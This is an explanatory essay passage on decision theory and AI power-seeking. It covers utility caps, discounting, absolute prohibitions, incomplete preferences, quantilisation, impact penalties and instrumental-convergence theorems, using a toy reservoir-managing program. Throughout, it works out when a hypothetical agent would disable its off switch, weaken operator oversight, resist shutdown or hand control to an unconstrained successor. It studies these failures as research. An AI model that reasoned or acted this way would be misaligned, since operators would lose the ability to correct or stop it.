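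Once a utility function can score whole histories, every possible behaviour maximises one. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple construction. Take any policy, and let h be everything that has happened so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour scores as much. (If a run can end early, the function must also stop awarding points once the agent first breaks the policy. Otherwise the agent might break it once to keep the run going and collect more points.) A sluice gate that a random number generator opens and closes is an expected-utility maximiser in this sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the similar example of a creature that just twitches, and notes that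 others had made the observation before Shah.

An agent whose choices look circular can still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions if each outcome is a whole history. Suppose someone takes an apple over a banana on Monday, a banana over a cherry on Tuesday and a cherry over an apple on Wednesday. Monday's apple and Wednesday's apple belong to different histories, so the preferences aren't circular. We therefore can't infer that a program will drain wetlands, collect steel or guard its off switch just because it maximises expected utility. We also need to know something about its utility function.

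Shah thinks people probably will build agents that pursue goals, but says this is a claim about people and their incentives, which the theorem can't prove. AI Impacts replies that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards pursuing goals, and that the case for worrying doesn't depend on those arguments, because any systems that very competently pursued goals different from ours would already be a serious risk. Training is one plausible source of the pressure towards goals. A program that burned energy by opening and closing the same gate all day would score badly in any training that graded the year's output, even though this behavior maximizes some utility function over histories.

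The AI researcher Alex Turner agrees that, in a trivial sense, everything maximises something. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that humanity maximises the function that gives 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to any other. He replies to Shah's argument by considering the functions people really write down. A gate that is either open or closed on each of 365 days has more than 10^109 possible histories, and nobody can choose a separate score for each. People instead write something short, such as a reward for each day's energy, which the program then adds up. With a function like that, the program can score more by continuing to run, on almost any day and in almost any situation.

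Turner's reply restores some predictive power, but only for agents that pursue the function their designers wrote. Training a system on a reward doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it.

### Bounds and attitudes to risk

Suppose the program's utility is the square root of the energy it produces. Each extra unit of energy then adds less utility than the one before, so the program is risk-averse. It would choose a certain 100 units over an even chance of 60 or 150, even though the gamble averages 105.

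In the earlier example, the operators halt plan B with probability q and leave the program with 40 units. Plan B is now worth

√130 × (1 − q) + √40 × q ≈ 11.40 − 5.08q,

and plan A is worth 10. The program drains the wetland only if q is below 0.276, compared with 0.333 when it simply counted energy. The operators' threat can therefore be slightly less reliable and still work.

Risk aversion does less to stop the program from weakening oversight. Plan C, which spent 5 units to cut q from 0.5 to 0.1, scores about 10.65 under the square-root function, so it still beats plan A. The most the program would spend on that reduction falls only from 21 units to about 18.

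Risk aversion makes the program give up more to protect itself when it has that option. The energy-counting program would give up as many as 10 units to remove a 20% chance that the operators would switch it off halfway through plan A. The square-root program would give up as many as 11.4, because it is risk-averse. The same risk aversion counts against draining the wetland, which is also a gamble.

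A more drastic change is to cap the utility function so that energy above 100 units counts for nothing. Plan B is then worth 100(1 − q) + 40q = 100 − 60q, which is never more than plan A is worth. At q = 0 the plans tie and the program may choose either, but even the smallest penalty for draining the wetland would then make it choose plan A. Because the cap limits how much the program can gain, designers can set a penalty larger than any possible gain, however much water the wetland holds.

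This works well only if plan A is certain to reach the cap. Suppose the program scores 1 if it produces at least 100 units and 0 if it doesn't, and droughts reduce plan A's probability of success to 0.95. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.999 unless the operators halt it. If they halt it with probability q, its expected score is 0.999(1 − q). The program therefore drains the wetland whenever q is below 0.049, even though its target is modest and plan B improves its chance of success by less than five percentage points.

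A program with a target may also have more output it can use to weaken oversight. In a normal year, plan B produces 30 units more than the program needs, and their only use is to make success more likely. The program would give up all 30 to cut the chance of a halt from 4% to 3%, provided it still expected to reach 100. The program that counts every unit would give up at most 0.9 units for the same reduction.

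The owners of a capped program lose any energy above the cap, including energy it could have produced without harming anyone. The cap also doesn't automatically carry over to successors. Suppose the program could hand the reservoir to a successor that maximises energy without limit and reaches 100 units with probability 0.97. The capped program ranks this above plan A's 0.95, so it hands over control to an agent that will drain every wetland it can. A square-root program has a better reason to build a successor like itself, since a less risk-averse one would take gambles that the square-root program ranks as bad.

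### Discounting

An agent that discounts the future multiplies utility by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each year of delay. Suppose a turbine again loses the program 10 units in the year it builds it, but now adds 8 units in every later year without end. Those gains are worth

8γ + 8γ² + 8γ³ + … = 8γ / (1 − γ),

which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.556. If the program runs for just three years, γ has to be above 0.725.

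Because the benefits of power often come late, a steep discount might remove the incentive to gather it. Suppose disabling the off switch uses 5 units this year and saves an expected 10 units in each later year. The program disables the switch if the discount factor γ is above 1/3, but builds the turbine only if γ is above 0.556, so any factor low enough to protect the switch also stops the program from building the turbine. If disabling the switch took 20 units, the threshold for disabling it would rise to 2/3, and a factor between 0.556 and 0.667 would give the owners their turbine and leave the switch alone. To find that range, the designers would have to know in advance how hard the switch was to disable, and the range would disappear if the program discovered an easy enough way to do it.

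Discounting future output does not stop the program from choosing a harmful plan whose gains arrive immediately. Plan B yields its extra 30 units this year, so the program drains the wetland even at γ = 0. Heavy discounting can also cause harm that lighter discounting would prevent. If silt from the drained wetland reduced output by 10 units in every later year, the program would drain the wetland if γ were below 0.75 and leave it alone if γ were higher.

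Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation that can either shut down or head for a state it can revisit repeatedly. They prove that, for any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the other state means shutdown is no longer the best choice, provided the agent is patient enough (its discount factor γ is high enough).

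The proof counts the reward for shutdown once and the reward for the other state at every visit, discounting later visits by a factor of γ per step. Suppose the agent reaches the other state one step later than it could have shut down, and returns every second step. Its discounted visits add up to γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.618.

The comparison in the proof also depends on the rewards being positive. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which shutdown has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward. An optimal agent in that model shuts itself down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but never does any work.

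Subtracting 100 from all the reservoir program's scores did not change its choice earlier, because every outcome lost the same amount. When plans run for different lengths of time, subtracting a constant from the score for each working year can change which plan the program chooses. If the designers subtract 140, a year of plan A scores −40, a year of plan B scores −10, and being switched off scores 0, so the program switches itself off. If they subtract 110, plan A scores −10 and plan B scores 20, so the program stays on and drains the wetland.

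A program that uses the same discount factor for every year has reason to give its successor that factor too, since both would then weigh year 6 against year 5 in the same way. A program whose utility function counts only this year has no such reason, and would build a successor that planned centuries ahead in exchange for one more unit of energy today.

### Absolute prohibitions

An absolute prohibition, unlike a penalty, holds no matter how much the agent would gain by breaking it. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes that an agent compare its options first by how well they uphold its duties, and use ordinary value only to break ties. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no amount of extra value can make up for even a tiny chance of breaking a duty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*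 also favours utilities of this kind, in which one consideration can outweigh any amount of another.

Barrington's main argument is that an AI system that wants to kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have worked out correctly that we would want this. Suppose that beforehand we gave wrong goals a chance of one in a hundred and the correct conclusion a chance of one in a million. When we learn what the system wants, wrong goals are still 10,000 times as likely, so forbidding the act is very unlikely to be a mistake.

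A prohibition can also stop an agent whose values are roughly right from replacing people. Barrington imagines that the resources needed to make a hundred people happy could instead make a million artificial beings ten times happier. A system that maximises well-being would replace the people with those beings. Designers could train it to believe falsely that people matter more, but a clever system might find evidence against the belief, or draw further false conclusions from it. A system with a duty not to replace people can believe the truth about the artificial beings and still leave people alone.

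The same approach might help with shutdown. An absolutist program doesn't need the exact balance that utility indifference required. It can prefer to keep running and still have a duty to leave the shutdown button alone and another to shut down when the button is pressed.

Ranking duties strictly above other goals is difficult because almost any act has some chance of breaking a duty. Suppose the program has a duty not to dry out the wetland. Even under plan A, there is a 0.001 probability that a sluice will jam open. If the program could lower that probability to 0.0009 by producing no energy, a strict ordering would make it give up all 100 units. If it instead counted only violations that were certain to happen, it could drain the wetland as long as there was a small chance that rain would refill it.

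Barrington's remedy is for the agent to multiply the seriousness of each violation by its probability, add up the results, and round the total to the nearest multiple of some number n. If drying out the wetland has a seriousness of 1 and n is 0.02, any risk below 0.01 rounds to zero, and the program can choose among such plans by how much energy they produce. Plan A passes, but if draining would certainly dry out the wetland, plan B fails no matter how much energy it produces.

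Rounding the total has an advantage over ignoring small probabilities because it accounts for how many people could die. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person has an expected weight of 0.000001, and the same chance of killing a billion people has an expected weight of 1,000. An agent that ignored all one-in-a-million chances would treat the two alike, but Barrington's agent, which rounds the total, takes only the first risk.

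Small risks can still add up. If a hundred separate acts each carry a 0.009 risk of drying out the wetland, the agent would round each risk to zero, but together the acts would have about a 60% chance of drying it out. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has already taken some risk, though he doesn't work out the details.

An agent that rounds in this way doesn't maximise expected utility, as Barrington shows with an example. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and exactly one chamber holds a bullet. If the bullet is in chamber 1, pulling the trigger kills Amber but saves many other people. If it is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and nobody else is in danger. If Ronnie knew that the bullet was in chamber 1, his duty would forbid him to shoot. If he knew that it was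 elsewhere, he would have no reason to frighten her. But while he doesn't know, he rounds the 1% risk of killing her to zero, and the lives he might save give him enough reason to pull the trigger.

Barrington thinks this is what an absolutist should do, but it has an awkward consequence. If Ronnie checked the chamber first, he wouldn't shoot, no matter what he found, so by his present ranking he does better not to check. Unlike an expected-utility maximiser, a machine that reasoned like Ronnie could have a reason to avoid finding out whether it was about to break a rule.

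Narrow prohibitions may reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly, since an act that would kill millions is almost never the best way to do a job. A rule that covered everyday risks would reduce it more. Prohibitions can also leave loopholes. If the program has a duty not to drain the wetland, it is still allowed to divert the stream unless the duty is worded carefully enough to rule that out.

Some writers expect advanced agents to drop such constraints, because an agent that violates the conditions for expected utility will sometimes miss out on reward. Barrington replies that this depends on how developers train the agents. In one of his schemes, developers punish an agent during training for prescribing a painkiller that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. Such an agent would not gain reward by becoming a maximiser. In another scheme, one module proposes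 acts and a second vetoes those that are too risky. He expects the proposing module to learn that forbidden acts are worthless, because the second module will block them.

That seems right for acts the second module recognises. But the first module also stands to gain from forbidden acts that the second misses, and a thorough search would find them. A duty that covers only the program's own acts would also permit it to write another program without the duty. If the duty covers its successors' acts too, the program has to estimate the risk of building each successor, and a small enough risk will round to zero.

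### Incomplete preferences

To get around his own theorems, Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), a shopper chooses between bundles of apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between the two fruits. The shopper may have no preference between three apples and three oranges, and still have none even with a fourth apple added, whereas a shopper who was indifferent between the original bundles would take the four apples.

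Thornley applies this idea to how long an agent runs. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A reservoir program that might run for one year or three prefers 130 units to 100 in a one-year run, and 390 to 300 in a three-year run. It has no preference between 130 units in one year and 300 in three.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operators will switch the program off after the first year, and the program can cut that chance to 10% by using 5 units of energy during that year. A program that maximises total energy interferes, because it expects 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 295 = 275 units if it does and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 200 if it doesn't. Thornley's kind of program compares the two plans separately for each length of run. Interfering gives it 95 units instead of 100 in a short run, and 295 instead of 300 in a long one. It does not interfere, because doing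 so would leave it with less energy in either case.

According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026 with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could step on a button that made the game last longer. The reward encouraged an agent to vary how long its games lasted. The researchers measured this with

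Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the game and the sum runs over all the possible lengths. With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time. The researchers also measured Usefulness, which is the number of coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

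Thorstad objects that an agent can get full marks for Usefulness and still lose a lot. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more and lets it reach a second coin. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins, but both agents get full marks for Usefulness. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary one 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases he would rather have kept his money. He forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail, just as the agent ignores the button's effect on the length of its game.

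Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and that the expected number of coins is a better guide to the latter. The loss of usefulness would matter a great deal at a reservoir, where a neutral program would switch itself off unasked about half the time if doing so were as easy as staying on. In the grid games, neutral agents also press the button that delays the end of the game about half the time. The argument for such agents is that they wouldn't give up anything to delay it.

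Agents with incomplete preferences may also make foolish trades. The reservoir program could swap a one-year run with 110 units for a three-year run with 300, and then swap that for a one-year run with 100. It has no preference against either swap, but it ends up with 10 fewer units than it started with. Barrington notes that arguments of this kind show only that an agent with incomplete preferences may make such trades, while the arguments for the other conditions are supposed to show that an agent that breaks them must. The program can avoid these trades by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse, but this requires a reliable memory.

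Whether an agent has reason to create a successor depends on what counts as the end of a run. If a run ends when the original program stops, but its utility includes energy produced after that, then however long the run lasts, the program prefers to leave behind a second program that keeps the turbines going. The second program need not have an off switch, unless the designers count the run as over only when every program the original has created has stopped too.

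### Changing the decision rule

An agent can also keep the same utility function but stop looking for the maximum. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough. A satisficing reservoir program might accept any plan worth at least 95 units. Plan A qualifies, but so do plans B and C, so the result depends on which plan the program considers first.

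Satisficing therefore removes the need for a harmful plan but doesn't make one unlikely. It also allows the program to hand control to a maximiser, which may be one of the easiest ways to get at least 95 units. A capped program has the same weakness if several plans are certain to reach the cap, but it avoids plans that might fall short of it.

Quantilisation, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, gives another reason to expect ordinary plans. The agent starts with a distribution of plans, such as the ones human operators would use. It ranks them by utility and picks at random from the top fraction x. No plan can be more than 1/x times as likely to be chosen as it was in the original distribution.

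Suppose the operators' plans yield an average of 90 units, with a standard deviation of 5 and a bell-shaped distribution, and one plan in 10,000 dries out the wetland. If those rare plans are also among the highest-yielding, the program's choice of x has these effects:

| Share of plans the program picks from | Average yield of ordinary plans in that share | Chance of drying out the wetland |
|---|---|---|
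| All of them | 90 units | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 98.8 units | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 103.3 units | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 106.8 units | 10% |

Each step down the table makes the harm ten times as likely and adds less energy than the step before. The program also can't find a good plan that no operator would have tried, which rules out much of what people might want from a very capable machine.

The guarantee weakens if the program makes many separate choices. If it picks from the top 10% of actions on each of ten days, a particular ten-day sequence could become ten billion times as likely as it was among human operators. Picking one plan for the whole period would be safer. The same bound applies to writing successor programs. If operators almost never write a program that maximises energy without limit, a quantiliser that chooses whole plans is unlikely to write one either, unless x is tiny.

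### Penalties on side effects

Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, keeps the maximising rule and adds a penalty for changing what the agent could achieve. In simplified form, an action scores

task utility − λ × average of |V_i(after the action) − V_i(after doing nothing)|,

where V_i is how well the agent could pursue some other goal i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the first experiments, the other goals were random. As Turner explains on AXRP, one test had an agent that could reach its target quickly by shoving a box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. With the penalty, the agent took a slightly longer path around the box, although nobody had told it that the box mattered.

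Suppose draining the wetland would change the reservoir program's ability to pursue three random goals by 60, 20 and 40 points, an average of 40. If plan A changes none of them, the program leaves the wetland alone whenever λ is above 0.75, because the penalty of 40λ is then larger than the 30 extra units gained by draining.

Turner explains informally that random goals would protect things people care about because the ability to do one thing usually goes along with the ability to do others. An agent that dies, for example, can't pursue any goal. In follow-up work, a single random goal was enough even in fairly large environments, and the penalised agent sometimes did better at its main task than one without a penalty. But the method measures the agent's abilities, not people's. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, points out that a broken vase is a problem because its owner can no longer use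 it. Turner answers that people's options are much harder to specify than a robot's, and that the two are often related. Still, a program that cannot tell reeds from grass could dry out the wetland without much change in its own abilities.

The penalty also applies when the program becomes more capable, which discourages it from seizing power but also from making useful improvements. If building the turbine changed the program's ability to pursue other goals by an average of 10 points, the penalty at λ = 0.75 would be 7.5, more than the 6 units that the turbine gained over three years.

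"Doing nothing" is hard to define. The original method compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. In an example from Victoria Krakovna's work, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will wreck the room unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing means letting the wind in, so the agent is penalized for closing the door. A reservoir program that had opened a sluice would have the same reason to leave it open while the wetland drained. The designers could instead compare each action with a world in which the program had never acted, but then the program might undo its own good work. Filan's example is an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

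The first program could avoid the penalty through a successor. If a second program gained control of the valley while the first program's abilities stayed the same, the formula's result would not change. The designers would have to include the second program's abilities in the formula too.

Turner has become less hopeful that such penalties can make very powerful systems safe, partly because of competition. He imagines a knob that sets how much impact a system may have. Many firms would set it independently, each would gain by turning it a little further than the others, and he expects someone to turn it too far. In the reservoir example, an owner who wanted the extra energy could get it by lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.7.

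## Which means are useful under most utility functions

In the calculations so far, we knew what the reservoir program valued. An operator who trains a program may not know what it has learned to value, but can still predict part of what it will do if the same means are useful for most goals.

### Omohundro's list and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to

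- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions;
- behave roughly as a rational agent does in economics;
- protect their utility functions from modification, and the systems that measure their utility from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and sometimes resists.

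Bostrom's 2012 version is the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that attaining any of several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one example. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own existence.

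Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine will want. If we know what its designers intended and trust that they succeeded, we can predict that it will want what they intended. If we know that they copied it from a human brain, we can predict that it may have inherited human motives. Without knowing either of these things, we can still predict that it will want the means that are useful for most goals. Bostrom expects this last method to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice which means are useful.

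The thesis doesn't specify how to measure a "wide range" of goals. Infinitely many utility functions favour staying on and infinitely many favour shutting down, so we can't compare the two groups by counting them. To claim that most utility functions favour something, we need a way to weigh one group against another.

### A simple count

Suppose the reservoir program can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. It could flood the valley for energy, fill the wetland with ducks, or dry out the land for building. We don't know its utility function, so we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes, independently and from the same continuous distribution.

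Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest utility, and the chance of an exact tie is zero. Shutting down is best with probability 1/4, so the program prefers to stay on with probability 3/4. If staying on gave it a choice among 99 outcomes, that probability would be 99%. The distribution could have any shape, as long as we treat the four outcomes alike.

The probability that the program prefers to stay on depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. If its utility depends only on whether the turbines are turning, and they turn in all three outcomes it can choose, those outcomes have the same utility. The probability then falls to 1/2.

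Uncertainty about what follows shutdown has the opposite effect. Suppose shutdown is equally likely to lead to either of two outcomes, and we draw the utilities of all five outcomes uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown's expected utility is the average of two draws, which is less likely to be very high than a single draw. It exceeds the highest of the other three utilities with probability 3/16, so the program prefers to stay on with probability 13/16, about 81%.

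### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows a policy that maximises its total reward with discount factor γ. Turner and colleagues keep the states, actions and probabilities fixed and vary only the reward function.

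They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function, and V\*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward an agent can expect under R from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

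If we draw the rewards evenly from between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A control room that leads directly to any of three permanent outcomes has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (This happens to equal the probability in the simple count, but it measures how much reward the agent can expect.)

Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking one reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states. For example, rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the program's four permanent outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and one of the outcomes that require staying on gets it in the other 18. Most reward functions favour an option, in their sense, if at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the alternative, whatever rewards we start with.

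Their main theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, so only the states they keep visiting matter. Suppose one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that contains a copy of the set another choice leads to, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first. If the agent's remaining options share no states with these two sets, at least as many rearrangements of rewards among states favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

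The proof pairs each reward function that makes shutdown best with one that makes staying on best, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for flooding the valley. Different functions that favour shutdown have different partners, so they can't outnumber the functions that favour staying on.

Such an agent therefore usually avoids shutdown when it can reach other permanent states instead. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him and the game stays on its final screen forever. If he turns right, he can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Turning right is therefore better under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's normal scoring.

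This argument holds only if the agent cares about the distant future. Suppose the program must pass through the control room to reach any of its three outcomes. If γ is 0, the program compares only the reward for being in the control room with the reward for being shut down, and each is equally likely to be higher. Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds for every value of γ, but it requires the options to match much more closely, including in when the agent would visit each state.

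### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Even a perfect agent won't always go where it would have the most power. In one example, rewards are drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent can move to a state with access to three lasting outcomes, which has a POWER of 3/4, or to a state with access to only two of the three, which has a POWER of 2/3. The less powerful state is the better choice whenever one of its two outcomes has the highest reward, which happens two-thirds of the time. Visiting the more powerful state first would then be a detour.

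Keeping options open can also protect things that people value. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room will usually avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot fewer options. If the reservoir program can't restore the wetland after draining it, similar reasoning favours leaving the wetland alone for now. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when agents that seek power, in their sense, will take it from others.

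### Agents that don't maximise

Some designers discussed in the previous section hoped to make an agent safer by changing its decision rule. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this may not remove the agent's tendency to stay on. The paper replaces optimality with a condition called retargetability. A decision-maker is n-retargetable from shutdown to staying on if, for each utility function that makes it choose shutdown, n rearrangements of that function make it choose to stay on. Rearrangements that start from different functions must also be different.

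If a decision-maker meets this condition, at least n times as many rearrangements lead it to stay on as to shut down. When staying on makes three outcomes available, n is 3, which matches the 3/4 from the simple count. Turner and colleagues had only conjectured that more options produce a stronger tendency.

The result applies to any rule that chooses among options only by their expected utilities, even one that always picks the worst outcome by the agent's own utility function. Of the 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the outcomes, an agent following that rule shuts down only in the 6 where shutdown gets 0, and stays on in the other 18.

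If a satisficing program picks at random between the two outcomes worth at least 3, it stays on in the 12 of 24 assignments where shutdown isn't one of them. In the other 12, it is equally likely to shut down or stay on, so no assignment makes shutdown the more likely choice.

Turner and Tadepalli also include quantilisers, but only those that start from a uniform distribution over the options rather than from what human operators do.

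An agent that always shuts down, whatever its utility function, is not retargetable. The share of reward functions under which an agent avoids death also depends on whether it scores outcomes or actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose only climbing down a ladder avoids death. An agent that scores where it ends up will climb down under most reward functions. An agent that scores only the move itself will climb down under about a fifth of them, because it ignores what happens next.

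Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents. One older learning algorithm never leaves the game's first room, so no choice of rewards can make it go elsewhere. A better algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will stay in the first room for a key if the key is worth more than a sword farther on, and will leave for the sword if the designers swap the two rewards. They only speculate that this applies to powerful real-world systems, because they don't know how a system's training rewards would shape its goals.

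### Goals that training leaves possible

Developers train a system until it behaves well, which rules out many of the goals it might have had. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that remain the "training-compatible goal set". It contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behavior was consistent with either a goal of getting the coin or a goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

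Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. It can either enter a shutdown state, which is also new to it, or do something else. Its behaviour in training didn't depend on the rewards for any of these new states, so if we rearrange those rewards, the resulting goal is still compatible with that behaviour.

Let n be the number of reachable states that the agent can revisit often enough, given its discount factor. The reward swap from the previous section matches each goal that favours shutdown with n others that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If the reservoir program faced an unprecedented drought in which it could reach nine such states, the share would be at least 90%.

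To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with it. If so, we could learn nothing from training about how the agent values new states. The CoinRun agent's behavior suggests otherwise, because it did the same thing in new levels as in old ones. A program that had learned to accept shutdown in ordinary years might therefore also accept it in a drought, although it might instead have learned to accept shutdown only when the reservoir was full.

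### Power as a larger set of gambles

These theorems assume that an agent adds up rewards over time in a world with a particular structure. Tarsney assumes only that an agent has a utility function over a finite set of at least three final outcomes, and that it maximises expected utility.

He represents the agent's situation as a decision tree, where either the agent or chance picks the branch at each point. A strategy is a plan that may include choosing at random. Each strategy determines a gamble, which is a probability for each final outcome. To choose between two branches, the agent only needs to know which gambles it could still get on each, and it takes the branch that contains the best one.

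Tarsney then asks what an agent with a randomly generated utility function would do. The probability distribution that generates the function must meet three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- It is regular, so it gives a positive probability to every range of utility functions, however narrow.
- It gives zero probability to functions that score all outcomes equally, since an agent with such a function would have no goals.

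A ranking of branches can be a convergent instrumental goal in three degrees. It is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked branch as the lower, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes the higher-ranked branch with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every distribution that meets the conditions. Agents break ties at random.

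In the simplest of Tarsney's definitions, one branch gives more power than another if it offers all the same gambles and at least one more. He proves that power in this sense is strictly convergent. The best gamble on the smaller branch is also available on the larger one, so no agent can do worse on the larger branch. For any extra gamble on the larger branch, some utility function ranks it above everything on the smaller branch, and all sufficiently similar functions do too. Regularity gives this set of functions a positive probability, so the larger branch has an advantage.

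The agent may not choose the branch with more options, because its favourite gamble may be available on both branches. Suppose the reservoir program can stay on and reach any of its three other outcomes, or stay on and get the shutdown outcome by doing nothing. If utilities are drawn as in the simple count, it strictly prefers to stay on with probability 3/4 and is indifferent with probability 1/4. If it breaks the tie at random, it stays on with probability 7/8.

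### When every agent prefers more power

Convergence becomes absolute if the larger branch extends the smaller one in every direction. Suppose the program can choose energy, a healthy wetland or dry building land as its target. With its present crew, it has a 60% chance of getting the target and a 20% chance of getting each of the others. With a second crew, the chances would be 80%, 10% and 10%. If M is the highest of the three utilities and S is their sum, the program can expect

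0.4M + 0.2S with one crew, and 0.7M + 0.1S with two.

The difference is 0.1(3M − S), which is positive unless the three utilities are equal. Every program that prefers any of these outcomes to another would therefore accept a free second crew.

Tarsney's proof generalises this calculation. Moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves the agent's best gamble on the smaller branch. The larger branch includes this improved gamble because it extends the smaller branch in every direction.

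An agent that gains from more power will take some risk to get it. If the program's utilities for the three outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, a second crew raises its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.85, so it would accept up to a 17.6% chance of the worst outcome to get the crew. If the utilities are 1, 1 and 0, the crew raises its expected utility from 0.8 to 0.9, and it would accept only up to an 11.1% chance. Without knowing the programs' goals, we can predict that both would take some risk, but not how much.

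This depends on the agent's utility depending only on final outcomes. Tarsney accepts that no goal would be absolutely convergent if an agent could also strongly dislike acquiring power. He thinks weaker forms of convergence might survive, because an agent we know nothing about seems as likely to like power as to dislike it. The two are no longer equally likely once we know that its developers trained it to dislike seizing power.

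### Different outcomes on each branch

Most actions rule something out, so one option rarely offers everything another does and more. In the original count, the program couldn't get the shutdown outcome by staying on, so neither branch offered everything the other did. Tarsney therefore considers a broader definition of power, in which it doesn't matter which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. One branch has at least as much power as another if relabelling the outcomes would make all of the second branch's gambles available on the first.

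Power in this sense is weakly convergent. A symmetric distribution over utility functions doesn't favour any outcome label, so a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of gambles to its relabelled copy as the reverse. Adding gambles to the copy can't make its best one worse, so the agent is at least as likely to prefer the enlarged copy as the original set.

The extra gambles may not help either. In Tarsney's counterexample, one branch leads to a single gamble and the other to a choice of two:

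| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only gamble on the first branch | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| First gamble on the second branch | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second gamble on the second branch | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the second branch contains everything on the first, plus an additional gamble. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first branch, and every agent that prefers outcome 2 takes the second. A random agent is equally likely to take either, so the additional gamble doesn't make the second branch more likely to be chosen.

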